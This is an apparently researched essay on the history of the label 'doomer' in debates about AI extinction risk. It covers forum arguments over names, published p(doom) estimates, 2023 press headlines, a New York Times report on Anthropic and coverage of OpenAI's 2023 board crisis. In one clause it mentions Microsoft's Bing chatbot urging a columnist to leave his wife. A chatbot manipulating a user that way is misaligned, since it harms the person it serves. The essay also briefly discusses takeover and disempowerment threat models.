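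One commenter replied more harshly that labels like this exist to reduce a whole argument to something small enough to ignore. They advised treating "doomer" as a slur and anyone who used it as uninterested in debate, and added that almost any label for a group of people lacks nuance. The author disagreed with both points, replying that people chose the names "rationalist" and "effective altruist" for themselves and that these names cover broad outlooks, while "doomer" covers a narrow factual belief that people may revise often. The author also said that some people who used "doomer" were only trying to describe something.

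One commenter used "doomer" for a set of beliefs associated with LessWrong and MIRI: that p(doom) is high, that AI will have little effect on the world before it is powerful enough to be very dangerous, and that advanced AI systems will behave as highly rational agents. The commenter thought "AI pessimist" would convey only the high p(doom), and wondered about saying "MIRI-style pessimist" instead. Two replies were favorable, one of them because there are other kinds of pessimist whose views should be kept separate. This was the most successful exchange in the thread, since it produced a phrase that was more exact than "doomer" and carried no insult, though only for readers who already knew what MIRI was.

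The most substantial objection came from a commenter who argued that critics needed some name for these people, who were spending tens of millions of dollars a year to promote a significant political programme. According to the commenter, they had once been the "AI safety community" or the "AI alignment community", but Yudkowsky had recently campaigned to replace those names with "AI notkilleveryoneism", meaning the aim of ensuring that AI does not kill everyone. Few people had adopted the new name, and the post itself did not mention it. Critics would be told that "AI safety" now referred to other people and that "doomer" was rude. "I don't want to be inaccurate or rude," the commenter wrote, "but if you make me pick one of the two, then I'll pick rude". The commenter promised to change if the group agreed on a name and used it.

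When another user asked who these other people were, the commenter cited Yudkowsky's complaint that "AI safety" had come to mean topics "affiliated with academic-left handwringing". The commenter thought this meant people like Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI. A third user replied that Yudkowsky was wrong and that most people call that work AI ethics.

This weakens the dilemma, because if "AI safety" still meant roughly what it used to, a critic could have used it without being inaccurate or rude. But the commenter was right that the group had made things harder for its critics. It is hard to object to an outside label while some of the group's best-known members are disowning the name it chose.

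Gebru also came up in the objection to "AI pessimist", when one commenter pointed out that she and the linguist Emily Bender are plainly pessimistic about AI. They are AI ethics critics, who stress the harm that AI does now and often regard talk of extinction as hype or distraction, and both are savagely critical of the people called doomers. "AI pessimist" would group them with Yudkowsky, their bitter opponent. "Doomer" at least keeps them apart, because it refers to the particular disaster that he fears.

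### Substitutes

Some people who worried about extinction were already dissatisfied with their own vocabulary. One of them explained on the Effective Altruism Forum why they avoided saying they worked on AI "safety". Following Yudkowsky, this writer counted an AGI as safe if deploying it carried no more than a 50 per cent chance of killing over a billion people. Almost nobody outside the field would guess that meaning, and listeners were more likely to imagine a harmless and useless machine, or a person who never accepts any risk. The writer also wanted humanity to build superintelligence eventually and have things go very well, and thought "safety" left out that part of the goal.

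The writer preferred "alignment" but expected to need a new word soon. One commenter thought "alignment" was broken because OpenAI had used it to describe InstructGPT, a language model trained to follow users' instructions, which in the commenter's view did nothing to reduce the risk of extinction. The commenter considered "safety" at least a start, since it made people think of AI systems doing unintended harm, and the discussion could move from there to extinction. Another commenter proposed "AGI x-safety", where the x stood for "existential". The writer replied that many people take "existential" to mean only extinction, and that any phrase with "safety" in it still sounds like preventing bad things.

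"Notkilleveryoneism" was meant to be too blunt for anyone to dilute. The LessWrong post *Levels of Doom* defends the word's narrowness. It distinguishes extinction from disempowerment, in which people survive but no longer control their future. Some people do not mind disempowerment. "Successionists", who want superintelligence for its own sake, may accept it and even some risk of extinction, while publicly recommending AI as a source of abundance and stability. The post therefore argues that it is useful to have a word that means avoiding extinction and nothing more. But many worried people count disempowerment as an existential risk too, and the word leaves it out. It also names a goal, so journalists have no easy noun for a person who holds it.

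In another discussion, users looked for a name for the other side that would be as short and catchy as "doomer" and imply the same amount of respect. Suggestions included "foomers", "vroomers", "sunnysiders" and "AI maniacs", and one user wanted "Mary Sues", after a kind of wish-fulfilling fictional heroine. One participant reported that the economist Tyler Cowen had used "doers" in an email.

"Deniers" caused a longer argument. Its supporters thought that rejecting the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement was unreasonable and closely resembled climate change denial. An opponent replied that climate scientists have trillions of data points, while there are perhaps a hundred about AI doom, so a person could doubt the danger from AI without being irrational. Another user remarked that people who think AI cannot go wrong would never accept "denier" the way the worried side accepts "doomer".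 That user assumed the worried side accepted the name, which suggests that at least some of them had stopped resisting it.

In a separate attempt to replace "doomer", Nevin Freeman settled on "AI prepper". One LessWrong user disliked it, while another considered it an improvement but slightly preferred "AI strategist" and also offered "risk mitigator". "Prepper" would have been a strange choice, since it commonly refers to the kind of survivalist the public already associated with peak-oil doomers. One of the users also found "optimist" and "pessimist" misleading. This person thought governments could achieve a treaty against superintelligence, and so was an optimist of a kind, but some people who expect AI to wipe out humanity also call themselves optimists, because they would welcome it. A third user saw no need for any of this, writing that it's "not that deep" and that "AI optimists think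 AI will go well and be helpful," while pessimists think the reverse.

Rob Bensinger, who has worked at MIRI, instead proposed names for ranges of p(doom) in 2024. People below 2 per cent are "AGI risk fractionalists", those at around 2 to 20 per cent are "AGI-wary", those at around 20 to 80 per cent are "AGI-alarmed" and those above 80 per cent are "AGI-grim". Other terms, including "AGI variabilists" and "AGI eventualists", describe people's views on whether and when to build AGI. This is the most precise of the proposals, and it separates what people expect from what they want done, but a speaker has to know someone's p(doom) to choose the right label for that range.

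*What is an "AI doomer"?*, an entry on AISafety.info, a question-and-answer site run by specialists and volunteers, describes Bensinger's scheme and states that no alternative to "AI doomer" has caught on. Isaac King gave one reason in *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024). He argued that p(doom) had become a sign of membership in the worried subculture and an easy target for everyone else, whose "pithy derogatory terms like 'doomer'" would easily beat more complicated phrases. He advised telling a general audience simply that AI is risky, or that "we're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology".

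King's point explains why critics kept the word, and the 2023 thread suggests why people worried about AI failed to agree on an equally short alternative. Every short candidate either had another meaning, as "AI pessimist" did, or needed explaining, as "notkilleveryoneism" did. One user thought the only hope was for somebody to start using a catchy name and see whether it spread, but "doomer" had already spread by then and needed no explanation.

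### Who counts as a doomer

AISafety.info defines an AI doomer as someone concerned about extinction caused by AI, or a comparable catastrophe. It notes that the people who say "doomer" often mean it as an insult. It then distinguishes three views that can earn a person the name:

- **Plausible:** extinction is likely enough to deserve attention and some sacrifices to prevent it. Many AI researchers, policy analysts and heads of AI laboratories hold this view.
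- **Highly probable:** people will probably fail to prevent extinction, but should try. Yudkowsky and others at MIRI hold this view.
- **Inevitable:** extinction will happen and there is no point in trying to stop it. Speakers often mean this by "doomer" in discussions of climate change, but few people take such a view of AI.

The word "doomer" also has looser uses. According to AISafety.info, people occasionally apply it to the idea that AI will put artists out of work, or that AI is doomed never to amount to much. Outside AI, it can mean anyone who is pessimistic about technology in general, though many AI doomers are hopeful about technologies other than AI.

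Published estimates show how much the choice of sense affects who counts as a doomer. Bengio gave his estimate to ABC News in Australia, and Hinton gave two at a question-and-answer session with METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Amodei told the news site Axios in September 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, ran the 2023 survey of researchers. In the table below, the survey's median answer represents the field, and LeCun is included for contrast.

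AISafety.info gives no figure for "highly probable". The columns below use a minimum of 80 per cent, which was the LessWrong author's first threshold and is the bottom of Bensinger's highest range. For "plausible", 5 per cent is enough, as it was for some people at the party.

| Who | Estimate | Source and date | Plausible (5% or more) | Highly probable (80% or more) | Inevitable | Bensinger's term |
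|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | above 95% | undated; above 90% in Alexander's list, March 2023 | yes | yes | no | AGI-grim |
| Hinton, own judgment | above 50% | METR session, June 2024 | yes | not on this figure | no | AGI-alarmed or higher |
| Hinton, allowing for colleagues' views | 10–20% | METR session, June 2024 | yes | no | no | AGI-wary |
| Amodei | 25% | Axios, September 2025 | yes | no | no | AGI-alarmed |
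| Bengio | 20% | ABC News, July 2023 | yes | no | no | between wary and alarmed |
| Median AI researcher | 5% | AI Impacts survey, 2023 | yes | no | no | AGI-wary |
| LeCun | below 0.01% | press report, April 2024 | no | no | no | AGI risk fractionalist |

Hinton is the hardest case to classify. If "doomer" means someone who finds extinction plausible, he qualifies on either figure. If it means someone who thinks catastrophe more likely than not, he qualifies on his own judgment, but not once he takes his colleagues' opinions into account. If it means someone who puts the chance at 80 per cent or above, neither figure shows that he qualifies, although "above 50 per cent" leaves it possible. He does not think disaster is inevitable, so a headline calling him a doomer would mislead readers who know the word from climate articles.

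The estimates are not strictly comparable. Amodei's "really, really badly" could include disasters that people survive, and the survey question also covered permanent loss of human power. Amodei's number is higher than Bengio's, but he may be no more worried if he had a wider range of disasters in mind. The figures also leave out what people do about the risk. In the "plausible" sense, Amodei, who runs a laboratory, and Yudkowsky, who wants the laboratories closed, are both doomers. AISafety.info similarly complains that "doomer" mixes up how likely someone thinks extinction is with what they think should happen next.

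No one has a "yes" in the "inevitable" column. Even Yudkowsky, whose "Death with Dignity" came closest to resignation, wanted people to keep working. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who once advised MIRI, has given probabilities of doom from 99.9 to 99.999999 per cent, and the top of that range is certainty for most purposes. But he also thinks people should stop developing AI, which would be pointless advice if he believed nothing could help.

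A speaker can use the ambiguity between these senses to mislead, or mislead by accident, without saying anything false. A well-known researcher who gives a figure of 5 or 10 per cent is a doomer in the "plausible" sense, but readers may take the word to mean "inevitable". The LessWrong author's advice to give the number avoids this, but it makes the sentence longer and leaves the problem of what the number measures.

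### One movement or several

In January 2025 the political magazine Palladium published *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025), which described a growing coalition that wanted to slow the development of AI for fear that it would destroy humanity. Landau-Taylor, who had spent some time around the rationalist community, argued that the coalition's activists had only sped AI up in the past and were on course to do so again. A LessWrong user strongly disagreed with many parts of the essay but recommended it on the site as the best sociological account they had seen of the past decade's efforts against existential risk.

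Several other users objected that no such single movement existed. One listed talk of "a singular AI doomer movement" among the rhetorical moves that let a critic keep acting superior. This user argued that more and more people were noticing what progress in AI might mean and would naturally react in different ways. The user did not expect a single safety plan and thought one might not even be desirable, given how uncertain everything was.

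According to the essay, the only policy that AI doomers mostly agreed on was slowing AI down to "buy time". A commenter replied that most organisations working on AI policy were not seeking a pause. The commenter said they wanted companies to be more open about what they were building, governments to direct research towards safety, and diplomats to prepare for international agreements, all of which they thought would be useful whenever AGI arrived. Another commenter asked whether nearly everyone on the worried side wouldn't also support more alignment research.

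Even the people who did want more time disagreed about how to use it. One commenter said most of those they had heard wanted it for technical work on alignment, whereas the essay implied they wanted it so that governments and institutions could improve. Another had come to doubt that a hundred years of technical work would be enough, and now put much more weight on raising human intelligence. A third was more hopeful about the technical work and thought the past ten years had produced some of the early steps.

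These are good objections to the essay's account of policy, but they do not show that the coalition was imaginary. Many of the people involved knew one another, read the same forum and took money from the same few donors. One of the essay's harshest critics on LessWrong wrote that "not being doomers isn't a better strategy", and so accepted both the name and the idea of a group that could have a strategy.

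Landau-Taylor also claimed that the coalition had abandoned the name "AI safety" and rebranded itself as "AI alignment". A commenter disagreed, and the history of the names supports the commenter. Some people had moved to "alignment" and Yudkowsky had moved on to "notkilleveryoneism", but plenty of others had kept saying "AI safety". No organisation had the authority to choose a name for all of them, which is also why the commenter who had offered in 2023 to stop saying "doomer" never got the agreed replacement they had asked for.

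## The New York Times and Anthropic, July 2023

While LessWrong users looked for a politer name, newspapers and magazines were printing "doomer" and "doomerism" for readers unfamiliar with the site. In July 2023 The New York Times applied the label to Anthropic, which was itself building advanced AI. Former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic in 2021 because they thought OpenAI had become too commercial. They called it an AI safety lab. By 2023 it had 160 employees and a chatbot named Claude, and had raised more than $1 billion from investors.

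Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, was already known for an alarming conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged him to leave his wife. According to Techdirt, Microsoft's chief technology officer called Roose's article about it one of the most-read in the newspaper's history. Anthropic then invited Roose to watch its staff prepare Claude 2 for release. He spent weeks interviewing executives, talking to engineers and sitting in on meetings, and published his report on 11 July as *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI* (2023).

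### Three headlines

That is the title of the web page. The headline above the online article was "Inside the White-Hot Center of A.I. Doomerism". In print, the article began on the front page of the business section, under the headline "Existential Dread? It Comes Standard With the Product."

All three headlines are about fear. The web page's title attributes it to the people who build Claude, and the print headline jokes about their mood. "Doomerism" presents the fear as a doctrine that people outside Anthropic also hold, and "white-hot center" places Anthropic at the center of that group.

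Newspaper editors usually write headlines, so Roose may not have chosen any of these. He uses "doomerism" only once in the article, near the end, as praise. He explains "A.G.I.", "alignment" and effective altruism, but not "doomerism", which he evidently expected readers to understand.

### Grounds for the label

The mood of the office was some of the evidence. Roose had expected he might hear about chatbots that help students and scientists, but found the staff "more interested in scaring me". One employee routinely had trouble falling asleep because of AI. Some compared themselves to Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bomb, and a history of the Manhattan Project was popular at the company. Roose felt like a food writer whose hosts at a fashionable restaurant wanted to talk only about food poisoning.

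According to Roose, many Anthropic employees thought that AI models were rapidly approaching AGI, and feared that such systems could take over and destroy humanity if people did not control them carefully. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, said some of his colleagues thought AGI was perhaps five to ten years away. Over lunch, another employee put the chance of a rogue AI destroying humanity within the next decade at 20 per cent. Anthropic had built a version of Claude months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but never released it because employees feared how people might misuse it.

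The employee who said 20 per cent is a doomer in the "plausible" sense but not in the "highly probable" one. That employee was one unnamed person out of 160, and Roose gives no figure for anyone else. Roose's statement that many of the staff feared a takeover is better evidence about the company because it summarises weeks of conversations, but he does not say how likely they thought a takeover was.

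Roose also described the company's ties to effective altruism, whose members were among the first to worry about existential risk from AI. Many of Anthropic's early hires were effective altruists, and some employees wore clothing from the movement's conferences or used its jargon, such as "x-risk". Much of the early money came from rich sympathisers, including Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, invested more than $500 million before his business collapsed. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, then a co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, and one of the foundation's senior staff sat on Anthropic's board.

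These ties help explain why so many people at one company had the same fear. They are weaker evidence of what any particular employee believed, since the movement also works on poverty and animal welfare, and its members disagree about how dangerous AI is. Daniela Amodei and her brother Dario, the chief executive, told Roose they sympathised with some of its ideas but rejected the label "effective altruist".

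Nobody Roose quotes calls themselves a "doomer", and he does not report asking anyone about the label. Kaplan described newcomers who arrived sceptical, saw how quickly the models were improving, and became "concerned about A.I. safety". Ben Mann, a co-founder, hoped for "a safety race" in which companies would compete to have the safest model. Both men used the word "safety", the name that most people in the field prefer.

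### Optimists at the white-hot center

Mann was also the least worried person Roose met. He told Roose, "I'm actually not too concerned", and expected language models to do far more good than harm. At first Roose thought this calm was out of place, but he found that many of the workers had similar views. They worried obsessively about what would happen if more powerful systems arrived before anyone had solved alignment, but they believed people could solve it. Roose noted that even the employee who gave a 20 per cent chance of doom gave an 80 per cent chance of avoiding it.

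By the end of the article, Roose had widened "doomerism" to cover any habit of thinking hard about how a product might do harm, so it could not mean resignation. He wondered whether the technology industry "could use a little more doomerism", and whether the founders of earlier companies would have avoided election interference, destructive algorithms and runaway extremism if they had worried as much. None of these harms amounts to extinction. Few people would mind being called doomers in this broader sense, but someone who read only the headline could not have known that he meant it.

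The label also fitted Anthropic awkwardly because the company was building the thing its staff feared. Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Roose that a developer who believed language models carried existential risk should stop building more advanced ones. Yudkowsky would have agreed. Dario Amodei gave three reasons for carrying on:

- Anthropic's researchers need powerful models in order to study the dangers of powerful models, and if it never released any, the public would be using less safe ones.
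- Some of the discoveries that make models more dangerous also help to make them safer. For example, Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written list of principles, and the method works only because the model understands language well enough to recognise when it is breaking one.
- If everyone with a conscience refused to build AI, only people without one would be left to build it.

Roose found the third argument less convincing than the others. He compared it to the claim that only a good guy with a gun can stop a bad guy with one, and pointed out that it assumes Anthropic's motives will stay pure under commercial pressure. It also assumes that other developers will go ahead whatever Anthropic does, a belief that the philosopher Torres said leads many doomers to join the race. Liang's objection stands unless that assumption is true, in which case people who fear AI can build it without contradicting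 themselves.

Roose also reported the suspicion that AI companies were stoking fear as a "backdoor marketing tactic", the charge that Weiss-Blatt had made against Sam Altman in April. He thought the safety obsession had helped Anthropic's image and strengthened its influence with lawmakers, but he found the staff's anxiety sincere enough to reassure him. His evidence for their sincerity is good but limited. He talked to engineers as well as executives, and they worried about their own products, but Anthropic had invited him and stood to gain from appearing careful.

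### Reactions

Early readers took more interest in the dread the article described than in the word "doomer". Simon Willison, a software developer, quoted the passage about food poisoning on his blog two days after the article appeared, without comment. A reader who summarised the article for effective altruists thought it was positive about Anthropic overall, and wrote that Roose had ended up encouraged by the company's "doomerism". The reader did not object to the word, although critics often call effective altruists doomers.

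Ten days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was a guest on Hard Fork, the podcast that Roose presents with Casey Newton. The New York Times' *Dario Amodei, C.E.O. of Anthropic, on the Paradoxes of A.I. Safety* (2023) introduces him as someone who "has been anxious about A.I. since before it was cool". In less than two weeks, the newspaper had described the outlook of the same few people as doomerism, dread, fear and anxiety. Amodei came to resent being called a doomer, but he did not express his anger publicly until 2025, when the word had acquired political consequences in Washington.

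That same July, PYMNTS, a news site about payments and technology, began its report on the launch of Claude 2 with the sentence "Artificial intelligence (AI) doomerism is having a moment." Roose had written that AI panic was "having a moment", so PYMNTS may have borrowed the phrase and replaced "panic" with "doomerism", the word in his headline. PYMNTS applied the term to industry insiders generally, called them "negative hype men", and mentioned estimates that humanity would end in five to ten years. Kaplan had given the same range, but for the arrival of AGI.

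Suspicion of Anthropic's motives outlasted the 2023 article's approval. In June 2026 The New York Times published an opinion article by the computer scientist and author Cal Newport, who had lost patience with an Anthropic report on self-improving AI. In *Dear AI Companies*, a post about his article, he calls this kind of publicity "doom trolling" and considers it hypocritical.

### Headlines elsewhere in 2023

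Techdirt had used the label before the Times, putting "AI Doomers" in the headline of an article by Weiss-Blatt in April. She claimed in its opening sentence that the mass media were making AI doomerism mainstream. She had seen British tabloids run headlines such as "Attack of the psycho chatbot", but was more troubled when serious publications printed the warnings of Harari and Yudkowsky. One of her readers commented that The New York Times "really loves AI doomers". But Techdirt is a specialist site whose readers already followed arguments about technology.

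The Atlantic brought the word to a larger audience on 2 June, three days after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement. *Human Extinction Makes for Brilliant PR* (Wong, 2023) reported the objections of several AI ethics critics to the executives who had signed the statement. The magazine also ran the article under the headline "AI Doomerism Is a Decoy", though neither Wong nor his sources use "doomer" or "doomerism" in the text.

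Critics saw the talk of extinction as a decoy. Deborah Raji, who studies algorithmic bias, told Wong that it draws attention away from problems that people could start solving now, such as racist facial recognition and biased medical diagnoses. Emily Bender said it made the companies' products seem more powerful. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, argued that companies were offering to help design a new regulator so that they could weaken it. As evidence of bad faith, Wong reported that Altman asked the US Senate for regulation and days later said that OpenAI might leave Europe if the EU's rules were too strict. This is good evidence that Altman disliked those rules, but he had written about the danger before he helped found OpenAI, which makes it harder to argue that he invented the fear to sell a product. Wong accepted that some signatories, including Yoshua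 Bengio, were sincere.

The Atlantic and the Times used "doomerism" in headlines within six weeks of each other, but with different meanings. The Atlantic meant a story that powerful companies tell about themselves, while the Times meant something that employees of such a company really felt. Both applied the word to people who were building AI, whereas the accelerationists used it for people who wanted to stop them.

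Between the two, Mollman (2023), in *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction ‘absurd use of our time…’*, reported Aidan Gomez's views for Fortune. The headline mentions human extinction, while "A.I. doomerism" appears in the caption under his photograph. In the autumn, Alex Kantrowitz used "AI Doomers" in a headline for TheWrap to describe the people who had warned of extinction. He allowed that they might have reached their conclusions in good faith, but argued that others were exploiting them. According to a summary published with the article when the trade site CMSWire reprinted it in November, their rhetoric might help the largest technology companies and threaten open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify.

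| Date, 2023 | Publication | Where the word appears | What or whom it refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Techdirt | headline | Yudkowsky, Harris, Altman and others who warned of catastrophe |
| 2 June | The Atlantic (Wong) | headline only | executives' talk of extinction |
| 16 June | Fortune (Mollman) | picture caption | debates about extinction |
| 11 July | The New York Times (Roose) | online headline and once in the text | the outlook of Anthropic's staff |
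| July | PYMNTS | first sentence | industry insiders' warnings |
| Autumn | TheWrap | headline | people who say AI may kill everyone |

Other prominent headlines that year did not use the word. Time's 12 June cover read "The End of Humanity", which Techdirt cited as an example of news organisations trying to outdo one another.

### Whether anyone has counted

Nobody seems to have published a count of "AI doomer" or "AI doomerism" in the press, so the claim that the word reached headlines in 2023 rests on examples like these. Researchers have counted related things, and their results show that conditions favored its spread to headlines.

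Brigitte Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched the news database Nexis on 8 June 2023 for articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk". She found more than 2,000 in English since 2005, about 200 of them in British newspapers. The number began to rise around 2017, several years before ChatGPT, so newspapers were discussing the danger well before they had a common name for the people who feared it. Nerlich wrote that one might take the astronomer Martin Rees for a "doomster", an older word than "doomer", though she thought that would be wrong. On 30 May 2023, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, wrote that 2023 was the year when extinction risk from AI "went mainstream".

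Coverage also became more anxious after ChatGPT's release. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) sorted sentences from news articles by the situation they describe, such as a warning or a risk. Sentences about warnings made up a much larger share after the release, and journalists more often wrote of "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without specifying any. When the danger is vague, readers learn little about what the people warning of it believe, and the label "doomer" classes those people as a type without explaining their beliefs.

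Extinction was still a minor topic. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found that 6.7 per cent of the North American coverage of AI's risks in its sample concerned existential risks, compared with 50.9 per cent for risks to society and 32.9 per cent for legal risks. (The categories overlap.) In Europe, the figure for existential risks was 9 per cent. A reader who saw several headlines about doomers in the summer of 2023 could easily have overestimated how common such headlines were.

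Two other studies cover The New York Times. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes an analysis of the Times and two foreign newspapers from June 2020 to September 2023, which found that journalists often treated AI's impact as unavoidable but its direction as uncertain. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) collected 366 articles from the Times, 172 from The Atlantic and 593 from Fortune, and classified them by type of risk. Someone could search that collection for "doomer", which the researchers had no reason to do because they were studying AI's dangers.

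The Conversation's *How apocalypse became a secular as well as religious idea* found 9,380 articles with "apocalypse" or "apocalyptic" in the Times, The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post between 1980 and 2023, excluding those about religion and entertainment. The same method would work for "doomer", but the search would have to exclude articles about climate change, 4chan and post-punk playlists. It would also have to include "A.I." with full stops, as the Times writes it, or it would miss Roose's headline.

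Until someone does this, the examples show only that large American publications were using the word in headlines by the summer of 2023. There may be an earlier headline that nobody has noticed, and the word may have been conspicuous without being common. In *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025), Wong dated the doomers' move into the mainstream to 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, but he was describing the spread of their fears, not of the word.

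## "Doomers" and "boomers" in coverage of the OpenAI board crisis, November 2023

Headlines that summer had used "doomer" and "doomerism" to describe what people thought, but in November reporters began using the words to explain what people had done. On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman, Musk and others had founded OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit, and the non-profit's board still governed the whole organisation, including a company it had since set up that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2023) gave one reason for the dismissal, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for the directors to do their job.

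Four of the six directors decided to remove Altman: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at a Georgetown University centre for security and technology. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, the chairman, who lost that post and resigned from the company.

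The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, and two days later replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming service Twitch. On Monday Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and his colleagues. More than 700 of OpenAI's 770 staff signed a letter threatening to leave unless he came back. Sutskever also signed it, and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. On 21 November OpenAI agreed to take Altman back, and Toner and McCauley soon left the board.

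Throughout those days, the directors did not say what Altman had been less than candid about, and reporters had to explain an extraordinary event with almost no information from them.

### The two camps

Axios' *The culture clash behind OpenAI's CEO firing* (2023) appeared on the Saturday and acknowledged that the board had not fully explained itself. The Economist's *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split* (2023) followed on Sunday, under the line "Doomers and boomers are fighting for AI dominance". The rhyme dates back to the 4chan cartoon, but here "boomer" meant someone who expected great things of AI.

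The Economist defined doomers as people who believe that AI, left unchecked, poses an existential risk and who therefore want stricter regulation, and boomers as people who play down the danger and stress how much AI could speed up progress. The only individual it named among the worriers was Dario Amodei of Anthropic. It named Marc Andreessen as the leader of the boomers, and placed Yann LeCun, the computer scientist Andrew Ng and the start-ups Hugging Face and Mistral AI near him because they had argued for lighter regulation. It also said the two sides had different commercial interests, since the doomers were mostly rich companies that had moved early and kept their models private, while the boomers were catching up and preferred open-source software.

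These people had taken public positions, so the magazine had reasonable evidence that the two sides existed. It had much less evidence that their quarrel had led to Altman's dismissal, which it described as the "most dramatic manifestation yet" of the divide. It called the directors' reasons "unclear" and mentioned rumours about his side projects and about how fast he was selling new products. It did not place any of the four directors in either camp, and thought Altman had some sympathy with both. By its own definition he was nearly a doomer, because he had asked Congress for regulation and signed the statement on extinction in May.

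Fortune published a similar account the same day. Lichtenberg (2023), in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*, set "accelerationists" against "doomers" and put Musk at the head of the doomers, although Musk had his own AI company by then. Lichtenberg wrote that the reason for Altman's dismissal was not publicly known, but that several reports pointed to worries about existential risk.

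Much of Lichtenberg's material came from posts by accelerationists, some of which Andreessen had shared. Matt Parlmer, who runs a manufacturing company, told "doomer people" that they had taken their shot with "this ridiculous stunt". Beff Jezos replied that doomers and effective altruists had always planned to infiltrate and subvert, and advised others to choose a board friendly to e/acc. The investor David Sacks wanted founders and investors to replace the board, and wanted the non-profit to become an ordinary corporation. Lichtenberg cited nothing to show that any of these men knew what the directors had discussed, but their posts are good evidence of how accelerationists saw the dismissal and what some hoped to gain from it.

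By Monday it was common to explain the crisis as a split between doomers and their opponents. The technology site BGR described the "doomer vs. accelerationist divide" as central to the drama and listed mass unemployment among the doomers' concerns. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists ran Goudarzi's *A tale of two camps* (2023). The Daily Beast had the boldest headline, *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* (2023), though in the text the writer was still asking what had justified the dismissal.

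Shear, who had not taken part in the decision, was the only person in the story who had plainly called himself a doomer. Vice's *‘I’m a Doomer’* quoted an August post in which he called himself a doomer but "basically e/acc" about everything except attempts to build human-level AI. According to Vice, he had also suggested in September that if AI was moving at a speed of 10, people should aim for 1 or 2. Gizmodo's *Former OpenAI CEO* claimed that the board had "undoubtedly" chosen him for these views. But it also reported that other executives, including Nat Friedman, the former head of the software site GitHub, had turned the job down, so the board may have chosen Shear mainly because he accepted.

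Criticism of the directors themselves focused on their ties to effective altruism. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* reported that Toner and McCauley had worked in the movement. In December, Fortune (2023) quoted Vinod Khosla, an early investor, blaming the board's "religion of 'effective altruism'". By then the online magazine Quillette (2023) was summarizing the "more lurid accounts", in which the "decelerationists" had voted the accelerationists out by four to two.

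The vote to remove Altman does not fit this story well. Toner and McCauley had only two of the six votes and needed both Sutskever and D'Angelo. Sutskever did worry about dangerous AI, and had reportedly commissioned a wooden effigy of an "unaligned" AGI and burned it at a meeting of OpenAI's leaders. But he changed his mind within three days, and it would be odd for someone acting to prevent extinction to do that because the staff were upset. None of these reports offered evidence that D'Angelo was a doomer, and he stayed on the board that took Altman back.

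Some writers also applied the labels to OpenAI's staff. The Free Press, an American online publication, cited one unnamed source in reporting that almost all the employees who threatened to leave were "of the e/acc mindset". People had other reasons to sign the letter threatening to leave. Murati, who signed it, later testified that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", and that she had wanted Altman to stay although she distrusted him.

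### The reasons that emerged

Shear was the first to contradict the two-camp explanation. When he took the job, he wrote in a post, reproduced in Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023), that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety". The word "specific" does not rule out a general disagreement, and Shear may not have known much then, since Gizmodo cited a report that he had threatened to resign unless the directors explained themselves to him. He was firmer a month later in Mercury's *If AI were up to Emmett Shear* (2023), where he was asked whether the dispute had been between AI factions and replied, "I think it had nothing to do with that". He said he had seen no evidence that Altman and the board differed significantly over how soon powerful AI would arrive or how dangerous it was.

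When Toner (2023) resigned at the end of November, she wrote that the decision to fire Sam Altman had been about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company" and that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". According to The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"*, she told The Wall Street Journal the same thing and explained her remark that the company's collapse would be consistent with OpenAI's mission. The remark had done the board great harm, and Toner said she had made it in reply to a company lawyer who was trying to intimidate the directors.

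In May 2024 Helen Toner gave examples of what the board had objected to. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, reported her saying that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release on Twitter, and that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. Directors who were not worried about AI causing human extinction would also have had reason to object to both.

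OpenAI's new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's removal. Its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024. The lawyers found that the old board's statement of 17 November had described its reasons accurately. They concluded that the board had removed Altman after a loss of trust between them, and not because of worries about unsafe products, the speed of OpenAI's work or its finances. They also found that the board had acted within its powers but hastily, without giving Altman a chance to answer, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

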